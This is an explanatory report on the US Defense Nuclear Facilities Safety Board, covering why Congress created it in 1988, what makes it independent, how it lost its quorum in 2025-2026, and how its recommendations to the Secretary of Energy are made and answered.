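# The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: Safety Oversight by Public Recommendation

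## The nuclear weapons complex and why Congress created the Board in 1988

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or the Board) is a small, independent US government agency that Congress created in September 1988. It oversees safety at the plants, laboratories and waste sites where the US Department of Energy (the Department) builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste from making them. The Board has five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and about two thirds of its staff do technical work. It acts mainly by issuing recommendations, which are formal, public advice to the Secretary of Energy (the Secretary), who must accept or reject each one in writing. The Board cannot issue an order, fine a company or close a plant.

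A private company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power station, and the NRC can suspend that license. No outside agency has similar power over nuclear safety in the weapons complex. The Department of Energy regulates itself there, while the Board monitors and advises it.

### Who owns, runs and oversees the sites

The Department owns the sites, but private contractors run them. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Two parts of the Department supervise most of the contractors' work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside the Department, runs the weapons programs. The Office of Environmental Management cleans up the waste and contaminated buildings left by earlier production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits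 federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Safety* (2020) that the Board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten active sites.

| Site | State | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford Site | Washington | Cleanup after four decades of plutonium production |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Idaho | Nuclear energy research; waste cleanup |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | California | Weapons research and design |
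| Los Alamos National Laboratory | New Mexico | Weapons research and design; production of plutonium pits, the cores of warheads |
| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada | Former nuclear test site; experiments |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Y-12 National Security Complex | Tennessee | Uranium processing and weapon components |
| Pantex Plant | Texas | Assembly and disassembly of weapons |
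| Sandia National Laboratories | New Mexico | Weapons research and engineering |
| Savannah River Site | South Carolina | Tritium work; waste treatment; a pit plant in preparation |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | New Mexico | Underground disposal of radioactive waste |

The danger at these places often depends less on the amount of nuclear material than on what people are doing with it. Plutonium metal can catch fire, and the smoke carries fine particles that lodge in the lungs of workers or people downwind and irradiate them for years. If workers gather too much plutonium or enriched uranium in one place, or in the wrong shape, they can accidentally start a chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen in warheads, can escape in a fire as water vapor, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. At Pantex, technicians handle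 high explosive and nuclear material together, so an accidental detonation could kill them and scatter plutonium beyond the site. NNSA replaced ceilings there to keep debris from falling on a weapon, one of several repairs that DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) credits to a Board recommendation. Hanford and Savannah River store highly radioactive liquid waste in underground tanks, and a leak can contaminate the soil and the groundwater that flows toward people living nearby.

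*Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a Department official in charge of field operations, listed the Savannah River tritium facilities, transport of nuclear material within sites, and liquid waste among the safety priorities still open in April 2026. In September 2024, NNSA reported that about 60 facilities were more than 40 years old and rated over half of them in poor condition. Meanwhile, the government wants to produce at least 80 new plutonium pits a year.

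### How the Department regulates itself

The Department sets safety requirements through regulations and directives. Regulations, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, bind contractors by law. Directives, most of them now called orders, are internal instructions that bind a contractor once the Department writes them into its contract. The Department must give the public notice and a chance to comment before it issues a regulation, but not before it changes a directive.

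The most important regulation for nuclear safety is Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It allows a contractor to operate a nuclear facility that poses any significant hazard only with an approved safety basis, which is a documented analysis of the hazards and the controls for them. The contractor first works out what could go wrong, such as a fire, an earthquake or a dropped container, and how badly each accident could hurt workers and people outside the site. It then chooses controls, such as sprinklers, ventilation filters or a limit on the amount of plutonium in a room. Department officials review the analysis and approve it or send it back. Once it is approved, the contractor must run the facility within those limits and check any change in the building or the work against the analysis.

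This arrangement is weak because the department that approves the safety basis also needs the weapons, and a costly control or a long shutdown can delay production. The Board's staff read the same analyses and visit the same buildings, and they have no production schedule to meet. But the Board does not write the requirements or penalize anyone for breaking them.

### Four decades without an outside overseer

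The nuclear weapons complex regulated its own safety from the start. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the Board, gives the fullest account of how this self-regulation developed. The leaders of the Manhattan Project answered to no outside safety agency. In 1946 Congress gave the complex to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both producing weapons and making their production safe. The commission appointed expert panels on safety but was free to ignore them. One panel warned in 1948 that disposing of radioactive waste in the same ways for decades would present "the gravest of problems." By the end of the Cold War, the complex held millions of gallons of high-level liquid waste in tanks, and its soil and groundwater were widely contaminated.

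When Congress opened civilian nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required them to hold licenses. Licensing had effects that nobody had fully planned, since the commission had to hire regulators, hold hearings at which opponents could speak, and write measurable standards in order to defend its decisions. Congress did not require licenses at the government's own weapons plants. Their safety rules remained orders inside contracts, and many contractors treated those orders as goals to reach eventually. The commission could in theory have cancelled a contract over safety, but it relied on the same companies for its weapons.

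In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, having concluded that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The NRC took over the regulation of civilian plants. The weapons complex passed to a new energy agency, and in 1977 to the newly created Department of Energy. Each was responsible for both production and safety, so the conflict of interest remained in the weapons complex, where the public could see least.

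The gap widened after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted. The NRC tightened its rules and placed inspectors at every licensed plant. A Department panel under John Crawford, who later sat on the first Board, found in 1981 that the Department had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new standards. The Department also trailed the commercial industry in setting training requirements for reactor operators. During the arms buildup of the early 1980s, the plants put off maintenance to make weapons.

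### What came to light

Documents released in 1983 showed that the Y-12 plant had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued, and the Department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from the hazardous-waste law. A federal judge in Tennessee rejected that defense in April 1984. The ruling opened the complex to environmental regulators, but the Department continued to regulate nuclear safety alone.

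Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, shut down in December 1984 after the Department disclosed that the ventilation system had released excessive amounts of uranium dust. Senator John Glenn of Ohio pursued the matter in hearings, which revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the valley of the Greater Miami River over three decades, and that another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride could not be traced in the records. GAO wrote 21 reports on the complex between 1979 and 1987. It repeatedly argued that the overseer had to be outside the Department, because the Department's own safety officials would lose out whenever safety competed with production for money.

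The explosion at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl power station in April 1986 turned a regional scandal into a national one. Hanford's N-reactor, which made plutonium for weapons, had a graphite core like the Chernobyl reactor. After the explosion, Secretary of Energy John Herrington, who had already reorganized the Department's safety offices in 1985, asked the National Academy of Sciences to have independent experts examine the Department's largest reactors.

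The 16 experts reported in October 1987. They did not expect another Chernobyl, because the American reactors lacked that design's inherent instability. But they found that nobody properly understood how these reactors would behave in severe accidents that civilian plants had to be able to withstand, such as a loss of cooling water. The defense reactors had filters instead of containment buildings, and the experts doubted that the filters would hold back radioactive material in a major accident. They also suspected cracks in reactors at Savannah River. They were harsher about management, describing "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors" whose word on safety the Department accepted because its own staff lacked the expertise to challenge it.

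In the most telling case, witnesses told Congress that from 1979 to 1986 four reactors at Savannah River had run at power levels substantially higher than their emergency cooling systems could have handled in an accident. The Department began to cut the power only in late 1986, after both the Academy's experts and a Senate committee had pressed it. Neither group could order the Department to act, but their outside scrutiny changed a practice that internal oversight had let continue for seven years.

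Energy Secretary Herrington accepted the experts' advice to set up a standing committee of outside specialists. He chose its 15 part-time members himself. Congress wanted a body that the Secretary could not appoint or dissolve.

### Why Congress chose advice over regulation

By 1987 few members of Congress disputed that the complex needed an outside overseer. They argued over how much power the overseer should have, and the bills varied widely on this point.

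- H.R. 783 would have placed the weapons complex under the NRC.
- H.R. 2047, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, would have created a new agency under a single administrator, who could suspend operations at a plant and set limits on radioactive emissions.
- S. 1085, which Glenn introduced in April 1987, proposed a board of three nuclear safety experts on the model of the NRC. H.R. 3123 was its counterpart in the House.

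The Senate Armed Services Committee, under Sam Nunn of Georgia, favored a weaker board whose advice the Secretary could decline. DNFSB's *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety* (1998) traces the final law to that committee's position. The report is useful on what Congress chose but less reliable on whether Congress chose well, because the Board wrote it to argue against being replaced by a regulator.

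The NRC did not want to regulate the Department's facilities. Its representatives said it lacked the resources and pointed out that the Department's reactors and plants differed technically from commercial power stations. The NRC also had no experience of weapons production and wanted to keep civilian and military nuclear work separate. Some environmental campaigners still favored NRC regulation, but most witnesses at the hearings did not.

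Congress decided against a full regulator mainly because of national security. A regulator with the power to stop work could stop the production of warheads, and opponents of full regulation warned that delay and expense in the name of safety would amount to "unilateral disarmament." The Cold War was winding down, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning a whole category of missiles, but nobody yet knew how much production capacity the country would still need, which added to the worry. Many policymakers also thought a conventional regulator was poorly suited to the technical problems of nuclear weapons work. But they acknowledged that the public would not support the nuclear deterrent indefinitely if the factories behind it seemed to be poisoning their neighbors. Congress therefore wanted a body that was strong enough for the public to believe it but had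 no power to halt production.

The Armed Services Committee also judged the Department's safety record more favorably than the evidence supported. In its report, the committee said the Department had managed safety well, and it quoted the Academy's experts on the contractors' "excellent records of safe operation" and the absence of major reactor accidents. But the same experts also concluded that the Department fell short in coping with its mix of production and safety duties. A senator who thought the Department careless could still oppose a regulator for fear of giving an outsider a veto over the arsenal.

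The argument that a regulator would delay production had a larger flaw. When the Board opened in October 1989, safety problems had already shut down all the major plants producing nuclear material, even though there was no regulator to order the shutdowns. Self-regulation had therefore failed to protect production, which its defenders valued most, though this does not prove that a regulator would have caused less delay.

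Congress passed the compromise on September 29, 1988, as part of the annual defense authorization act. The Board must review the design of each new defense nuclear facility before construction begins, but its action or inaction "may not delay or prevent" the Secretary from building it. To give the Board's advice weight, Congress required that its members be respected experts and that the Secretary respond publicly. DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation*, an earlier text of the law, also directs the Board to use its fifth annual report to recommend whether its functions should be continued, changed or ended, and whether another form of independent oversight should replace it. Proposals for a true regulator have resurfaced several times since.

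### The Board's mission, size and budget

The original law listed the Board's functions but did not state a mission. Congress added one in January 2013 and expanded it in December 2019 to cover workers explicitly. The current text, reproduced in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), requires the Board to give the Secretary "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations" to support "adequate protection of public health and safety," including that of employees and contractors. It also describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the sites. Congress thus wrote self-regulation into the Board's charter and gave the Board the task of making it work better.

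The Board reviews the Department's safety standards and how well the sites follow them, investigates accidents and unsafe practices, analyzes design and operating data, examines new facilities before and during construction, and makes recommendations.

The law caps the staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees, down from 150 in the earlier text. The Board had 112 in fiscal year 2025, when it spent $42.6 million. Congress gave it $42 million for 2026, $3 million less than the White House requested, according to *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) in the nuclear trade publication ExchangeMonitor. The White House again requested $45 million for 2027, enough for 120 staff. In May 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would keep funding at $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB would again receive $42 million under House Apps bill* (2026).

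The work the Board oversees is growing much faster. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy puts NNSA's weapons spending at $20.4 billion for 2026, nearly 500 times the Board's budget, and asks for $27.4 billion for 2027.

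## What makes the Board independent, and what can disable it

The statute describes the Board as an "independent establishment in the executive branch." The Secretary cannot appoint its members, direct its staff or abolish it, which is what Congress wanted in 1988. But the President, for whom the Secretary works, nominates the Board's members, names its chair and decides how much money to request for it. Most of the rules that protect the Board guard it against the Department, not the White House. In October 2025 the Board fell to one member out of five, too few to make a recommendation, and the Department had no formal part in the decline.

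### Who may serve

Members must be civilians, US citizens and "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety." Expertise matters more here than at a regulator, because the Board can rely only on its reasoning and the reputation of the people who sign its recommendations. No more than three of the five members may belong to one political party, so a President who fills every seat must give at least two to people outside that party. Only the Senate can enforce these rules, by refusing a nominee, and neither requires the President to fill a seat.

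The law also requires the President to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to keep a list of qualified candidates, but the President may ignore it.

No member may work for the Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either. The ban covers only current ties, and all three members in office at the end of 2024 had worked in the complex they were overseeing. Joyce Connery, the chair, came from NNSA, according to ExchangeMonitor (2024). Thomas Summers, a retired Air Force colonel, had been a senior adviser in NNSA's weapons program office, and Patricia Lee had spent two decades in leadership posts at Savannah River National Laboratory. Few people learn to handle plutonium anywhere else, so a ban on past ties would leave the President very few candidates. Allowing those ties means that members judge the work of former colleagues. The Board's statute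 also sets no waiting period before a departing member takes a job with a contractor.

Board members serve five-year terms, and Congress staggered the first ones so that one seat would open each year. On that schedule, a President could replace a majority within three years of taking office. A member may serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years into the first, and nobody may serve a third. Each term runs on a fixed schedule, even while the seat is empty. Lee's term began in October 2022, but the Senate did not confirm her until July 2024. She has about three years in office instead of five, and she missed eligibility for a second term by about three months.

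### Staff, money and an inspector general

The Board hires its own engineers, so it does not depend on the Department's experts to find faults in the Department's plants. The chair needs the Board's approval to appoint or remove the two most senior employees, the Executive Director of Operations and the general counsel. Each member has one vote and the same right to information as the chair. The President picks the chair, and these rules keep the chair from running the Board alone.

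The Board has less control over its money. Each year the White House decides how much to request for the Board, and Congress decides how much to provide. Congress has tried to keep the White House from underfunding the Board unnoticed. Within ten days of each presidential budget, the Board must tell the congressional defense committees in writing that the requested sum is enough for its mission. Whenever the Board sends the White House a proposal for legislation, it must send Congress a copy at the same time.

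The Board shares an inspector general with the NRC, who audits the Board's management and investigates misconduct. The Board is so small that it could hardly support a separate office. The arrangement also gives it a critic who is independent of the Department, but the inspector general examines the Board's conduct, not the safety of the plants.

### The missing protection against removal

The statute, as published by DNFSB in April 2023, has no clause limiting the President's power to dismiss a member before a term ends. The laws establishing many other commissions have one, typically allowing dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. Members of the Board could have argued, at most, that their fixed terms and the word "independent" implied a similar protection.

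The argument that the Board's members have implied protection from removal is now weak. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), an article on a blog about federal agencies, reports that the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, ended removal protections at independent agencies. The Board's members never had a written protection to lose, but the ruling made it much less likely that a court would infer one or that Congress could usefully add one now.

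A single dismissal can leave a board without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for it to act. In January 2025 the President removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions. Paretti, Wiles and Devlin (2025) explain in *National Labor Relations Board Continues Routine Operations with Lack of Quorum* that her removal left two members and no quorum. The safety board is just as exposed whenever it has exactly three members, as it did for most of the years from 2019 to 2024.

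A President can also influence the Board without dismissing anyone. In late 2024, after 18 months of work, the Board finished its first plan for recruiting and managing its workforce. Officials withdrew the plan in February 2025 to align it with an executive order. In June they told GAO, which was reviewing the Board's management, that they did not know when they would reissue it.

The Board's own decline, however, came from vacancies rather than dismissals. Between 2023 and 2025 one member resigned, one retired and one reached the end of his term. Their seats stayed empty partly because of an earlier failure inside the Board.

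### The divided Board of 2018

The Board last had all five members in 2017, and they did not work well together. Two outside reviews in 2018 found that hostility among the members was a main cause of the agency's troubles, according to GAO's September 2025 review. The inspector general conducted one, and the Board hired the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that studies how government agencies are run, to conduct the other. The period of conflict included a 2017 proposal to abolish the Board.

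The quarrel spread to the staff. In a 2017 survey of employee engagement and satisfaction, the agency scored about 39 out of 100. The inspector general recommended that members explain themselves to the staff when they voted against the staff's technical opinion or declined to vote, which suggests they had not been doing so. NAPA wanted members to concentrate on strategy and leave day-to-day technical work to employees. It also recommended changing the membership and appointing an executive director to run the agency. Division is a particular problem for an agency that can only persuade, and the reviewers concluded that the Board had become less effective in dealing with both Congress and the Department.

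Congress acted on several of these points. In December 2019 it required the Board to have an executive director and barred members from staying on after their terms ended except to preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the second change was meant to move out uncooperative members. A year later Congress relaxed the open-meetings law for the Board so that members could discuss a problem privately before taking public positions. They may not vote at such a meeting. The general counsel and at least one member from each party represented on the Board must attend, and the Board must publish a summary within two business days.

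GAO judged that by mid-2025 the Board had fully carried out 36 of 41 recommendations that GAO, the inspector general and NAPA had made since 2015. That count is slightly generous, because it includes four that the inspector general had not yet closed but expected to close that year. The Board had begun publishing how each member voted, with any dissents, and had signed an agreement with the Department on how the two agencies would deal with each other. The staff survey score had risen to 70 in 2024.

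The five unfinished items all came from NAPA:

- **Workforce planning.** The withdrawn plan named goals but nobody responsible for meeting them and no dates. GAO's one new recommendation was to add both.
- **The division of work between members and staff.** The Board had trouble filling the executive director's post and deciding what authority to give it. The first director resigned in August 2022, and the current one, Mary Buhler, received her delegated powers only in January 2024.
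- **Internal communication.** Managers explained one reorganization in August 2024 carefully and several later ones less well, which left some employees feeling insecure.
- **Procedures.** At the end of 2024 almost 60 percent of the Board's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review, because technical work kept taking priority.
- **Membership.** Every member from 2018 had left, but the President and the Senate had not replaced them all.

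The first four are ordinary management problems that the Board can fix itself, but it has no power over the fifth. Congress had made it easier for difficult members to leave without making it quicker to replace them, and officials told GAO that it would now be hard to replace members as fast as they left.

### How the quorum rule works

The rule has a normal case, a way of avoiding a loss and a temporary substitute for a quorum.

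1. Three members make a quorum. A majority of those who take part in a vote decides, so two votes can carry a decision when three members participate.
2. A member whose term has ended must leave, unless leaving would cost the Board its quorum. In that case the member may stay until a new appointment makes them unnecessary.
3. If a vacancy breaks the quorum anyway, a period of up to one year begins. The chair has 30 days to notify the congressional defense committees.
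4. During that year the chair may use the Board's main powers after consulting another member. To issue a recommendation or open an investigation, the chair must first wait 30 days after notifying the committees and must obtain another member's agreement. The chair then has 30 days to report the step to the committees.
5. The period ends after one year, or sooner if the Board regains a quorum. The statute provides no extension. A new year can begin only after the Board has regained a quorum and lost it again.

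In a letter, the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a coalition of groups from communities near the weapons sites, called this arrangement a "temporary one-year statutory quorum." That makes it sound slightly better than it is, because the Board still has no quorum during that year. Instead, the chair temporarily exercises the Board's powers, with a second member as a check.

### From three members to one

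The Board never lost its quorum in its first 34 years of operation. It then did so twice in 16 months.

| Date | Event | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A member resigns; quorum lost | 2 |
| July 2024 | The Senate confirms Patricia Lee; quorum regained | 3 |
| October 2024 | Joyce Connery's term ends, but she stays to save the quorum | 3 |
| January 31, 2025 | Connery retires; quorum lost again | 2 |
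| October 18, 2025 | Thomas Summers's term ends | 1 |
| January 31, 2026 | The one-year exception expires | 1 |

The exception worked as Congress intended during the first loss of quorum. On January 26, 2024, three months into that loss, the Board sent the Secretary a recommendation on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos. No other part of the statute would have allowed it, and because Connery and Summers were the only members in office, both had to agree. The Secretary accepted the recommendation that May.

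Replacing the lost member took far longer than writing the recommendation. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that the White House announced its intention to nominate Lee in February 2023, eight months before the Board lost its quorum. The Senate confirmed her 17 months after that announcement, and she joined the Board in September 2024. President Biden announced another nominee, William White, in May 2024, but White never took a seat. ExchangeMonitor reported that his nomination was still waiting for a Senate vote in December, while Connery stayed on past her term to keep the Board at three members.

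The rule allowed Connery to stay but did not require it, and she retired at the end of January 2025. Summers became acting chair and needed the agreement of the second member, Lee. Allowing for the notice and waiting periods, the two were able to issue recommendations by the beginning of April at the latest. They had not issued any by September 2025, when GAO still listed the Los Alamos recommendation as the Board's most recent. Instead, they relied on reporting requirements, which oblige the Secretary to provide a report or briefing. They sent three in the nine days before Summers left, according to a list attached to their last joint letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2025).

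Summers could not stay on as Connery had. The law allows a member to remain only to preserve a quorum, and by October 2025 the Board had none, as ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch* (2025) pointed out. The drafting is seriously flawed because it protects the third member, whose departure still leaves the Board a year in which to act, but not the second, whose departure leaves nobody to give the agreement that the exception requires.

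### Whether one member could use the exception

On a close reading of the statute, the Board lost its main power, the ability to issue recommendations, on October 18, 2025. The one-year period still had three and a half months to run when Summers left, and press coverage treated January 2026 as the date the power would lapse. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, wrote that the Board would lose it by January unless the Board gained members.

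The exception gives the Board's powers to the chair, acting "in consultation with an eligible member," and defines an eligible member as someone other than the chair, so one person cannot be both. If Lee was the chair, she had no eligible member to consult, and if she was not, nobody could invoke the exception. It is unclear whether she ever became chair. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) called her the acting chair, but under the statute, the President designates the chair and only the vice chair can fill in. She signed Lee (2026), a report to Congress dated January 6, as "Board Member."

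The statute allows a recommendation if "any eligible member concurs." This condition is best read as applying even when no such member exists, though a lawyer could argue that it then falls away. Every use of the exception requires consulting an eligible member, which makes no sense without a second person. Congress also plainly wanted two people behind each recommendation, since it had already reduced the number from the usual three.

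Whether a single member may hold hearings is less clear. The statute allows fewer than three members to hold them, which appears to include one. But another clause gives the power to hold hearings to the Board "or a member authorized by the Board," and a board without a quorum may be unable to give that authorization. Board officials told GAO that after a year without a quorum they would be unable to hold hearings or issue recommendations.

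One new appointment would have revived the exception if the member had arrived before January 31, 2026. Since that date, two appointments have been needed. With only two members and no exception, the Board still could not make a recommendation.

### What passed to the staff

Before leaving, Summers delegated to senior officials what a Board press release, DNFSB (2025), called "limited authorities", including the power to issue reporting requirements. The engineers and resident inspectors kept working, and the Board could still press the Department for answers. In an interview after he left, Summers said the one-member Board would lose some powers and keep others, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB authority reduced with only one member*.

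It is uncertain whether this delegation is legal. The statute expressly lets the chair delegate administrative functions: hiring and supervising employees, organizing offices and spending money. The power to demand reports belongs to the Board as a whole and appears in a different part of the law. When Summers delegated that power, he was exercising it under the one-year exception. The statute does not specify whether an acting chair may delegate a power he holds temporarily, or whether the staff keep it after the year ends. A Secretary who did not want to answer a demand would have grounds to question it, and the Department has since cited the missing quorum to explain some unanswered requests.

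The vacancy also loosened supervision inside the agency. By law, the executive director reports to the chair, and the Board must approve hiring or removing the director. With no clearly designated chair and no quorum, Buhler had no functioning board above her. In November 2025 she changed the membership of a panel that reviews senior executives' performance, appointments that Summers had approved before he left, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). This was a small administrative matter during a government shutdown, but it shows that Buhler was making decisions. NAPA had wanted staff to run the agency day to day under a board that set its direction, but by then they were running it largely without a board.

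A Board member and several officials told GAO that the Department might take the Board's letters less seriously without a full panel of experts behind them, but Department officials said the state of the Board made no difference to their daily dealings with it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) supported the Board's officials on the central point, finding that the lack of a quorum kept the Board from using its full authority.

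### The wait for nominations

The law gives the President 180 days after a term expires to nominate a successor. If he misses that deadline, he must send the Senate Armed Services Committee a report with his reasons and a plan for making the nomination, then report again every 90 days until he makes it. The 180 days for Summers's seat ran out in mid-April 2026. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and the Board cannot fill a seat itself.

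The Board's officials had told GAO that they do not offer nominations, but by the autumn of 2025 the Board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. In November 2025 the inspector general reported that the Senate had received no nominations. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to a trade report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico campaign organization. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the Arms Control Association's announcement of a briefing on November 12, 2026, stated that the White House had "failed to nominate the requisite number of board members." The association campaigns for stronger oversight, but its account fits the earlier official record.

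Lee's term ends in October 2027. She and Summers both told GAO that they had waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. If the Senate moves no faster for two people nominated in December 2026, Lee will have to leave before they arrive, because there will be no quorum for her to preserve. The Board would then have no members and would need three new ones before it could vote.

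## How a recommendation is made and how the Secretary must answer it

A recommendation is formal advice to the Secretary to take specific measures that the Board "determines are necessary to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety." It can concern one building, a work practice, a safety standard for the whole complex or a gap in research. The Board cannot recommend measures that would merely be useful, and it must also consider whether its measures are technically and economically feasible. The Board has had no clear power to issue recommendations since October 2025, when it was reduced to one member, but the Department must still complete its work on earlier ones.

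A recommendation requires the Secretary only to answer in writing and then carry out whatever he or she accepts, whereas an NRC order requires a power company to act.

The Board also sends the Secretary ordinary letters, which need no reply unless they contain a reporting requirement. In January 2021, for example, it wrote to the Department about faults in the standard for ranking nuclear facilities by hazard. According to DOE's *Department of Energy Final Decision and Reasoning Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities* (2021), the Board sent that letter for information only. Five months later the Board raised the same faults in a revised recommendation, and the Secretary had to state whether the Department would fix them.

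A recommendation also differs from the vote of an ordinary advisory committee because the Secretary must by law respond to it, even to reject it. An agency can usually set aside a committee's vote without responding, as the Atomic Energy Commission could with its expert panels.

### The procedure step by step

The U.S. Code's *§ 2286d. Board recommendations* sets out the normal course.

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, with its findings, data and analysis, at least 30 days before the final version. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and the Board may grant more time.
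2. The Board votes to amend the draft, issue it unchanged or drop it. If it issues a recommendation, it publishes the text and the related correspondence in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comment for 30 days.
3. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and to describe what the Department will do. The Board may allow up to 45 more days. The Secretary publishes the answer, and the public again has 30 days to comment.
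4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. The Secretary must publish it with reasons and report it to six committees of Congress.
6. Within 90 days of publishing the decision, the Secretary sends the Board an implementation plan for whatever the Department has accepted. The Secretary may take another 45 days after explaining the delay to the Board and the committees.
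7. The Secretary completes the plan within a year of sending it, or reports to the committees why the work is late and when it will end.

If the Secretary accepts the whole recommendation at step 3, steps 4 and 5 do not apply. DNFSB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the 90 days for the plan then start when the acceptance is published.

The Board must pass all public comments to the Secretary, but neither has to reply to the commenters. The duty to publish does not cover classified information or certain unclassified nuclear information that the Secretary restricts by order, so the Secretary, who receives the advice, has some control over how much of it the public can read.

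### What Congress added in 2013

Before January 2013, recommendations had no draft stage, and the Board published each one promptly after the Secretary received it. Congress then gave the Secretary the chance to comment on a draft first. It also required the Board to "specifically assess risk" whenever sufficient data exist, and added the energy committees of both chambers to those that receive the Secretary's reports. Another clause, which the Board reproduces beside the statute, bars anyone from reading these changes as lowering nuclear safety standards.

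The draft stage lets the Department correct mistakes before the Board commits itself in public. The Department's *Desk Reference*, a guide for its own staff, advises officials to check a draft's facts and legal authority, and not to reveal whether the Department will accept it. The Secretary does not have to comment. The draft stage adds at least a month's delay and makes the process somewhat less open. If the Board drops a draft after hearing from the Secretary, the section does not require either of them to publish it.

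The duty to assess risk has required little of the Board in at least one important case. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020), which concerned the Department's main nuclear safety regulation, came with a risk assessment a few paragraphs long. The assessment does not estimate how likely an accident was or how many people one could hurt. It argues that the regulation governs the most hazardous facilities, and that with a weak regulation the Secretary could not "consistently ensure adequate protection." The Board was within the law, since the duty applies only where the data suffice, and risk is hard to calculate for a rule that covers many different buildings. Even so, the Secretary received mostly an argument about rules instead of the assessment of risk that Congress had asked for.

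### Adding up the deadlines

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation in full and nobody asks for extra time, the Department has 30 days to comment on the draft, 45 to answer the recommendation and 90 to produce a plan, for a total of 165 days. Another year to complete the work brings the total to 530 days. This excludes the time the Board needs to finish its text and any delay in publishing.

A dispute takes longer. The Secretary can take 30 days to comment on the draft, 90 to reject the recommendation, 30 more to make a final decision that accepts at least part of it, and 135 to write the plan. That adds up to 285 days before the plan is due, or 650 with the year for completion. Those totals exclude the Board's reconsideration at step 4, which has no time limit, and any extra time the Board may grant for comments on a draft, which the law does not cap.

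### What happens when the Secretary is late

If the Secretary misses the deadline for commenting on a draft, the Board can go ahead without the comments. The section sets no penalty for missing its other deadlines and gives courts no role in enforcing them.

The largest gap is at step 3, the Secretary's answer. The statute treats silence as neither acceptance nor rejection, and the Board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation only if the Secretary "rejects" something in a response. A Secretary who never responds therefore stalls the procedure and faces less scrutiny than one who openly refuses, because there is no final decision to publish and there are no reasons to send to Congress.

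The Secretary can take 45 more days to prepare a plan, or more than a year to carry it out, without anyone's permission, but must tell Congress why in each case. DOE's *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an annual report to Congress, states that completing a plan usually takes more than a year because of the scope and complexity of the work.

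The Board can add some pressure by reporting to Congress. Twice a year it must tell Congress what information the Secretary has denied it, and in an August 2025 letter it told the Department that late work under an implementation plan might appear in that report. The report only publicizes such problems, so its effect depends on someone in Congress taking an interest.

### Two ways out after acceptance

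The Secretary can accept a recommendation and later decline to carry it out on the grounds that the work is "impracticable because of budgetary considerations" or that it would affect the Department's ability to meet the annual requirements for the nuclear weapons stockpile. In either case, the Secretary must send the President and the six committees a report containing the recommendation and the determination.

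These exceptions address a fear that shaped the 1988 law, that an outsider could stop warhead production. They give the Secretary wide discretion. The Secretary alone decides whether a ground applies, and the section sets no threshold for cost or for the effect on the stockpile and requires no approval from the President or Congress. But a Secretary who uses an exception has to admit in writing that cost or weapons took priority over a measure the Board thought necessary for safety.

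### Emergencies

If the Board finds an "imminent or severe threat to public health and safety," it skips the draft stage and sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Board must promptly publish the recommendation and send it to Congress, and the President must promptly give the committees the decision and the reasons for it.

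The emergency route gives the final decision to the President instead of the Secretary, who runs the plants. It gives the Board no power to stop work, even if the Board believes that people are about to die. The only time limit is "promptly". As worded, the section sets no deadline for an implementation plan after an emergency, because the 90 days start when the Secretary publishes a final decision, and in an emergency the President makes that decision.

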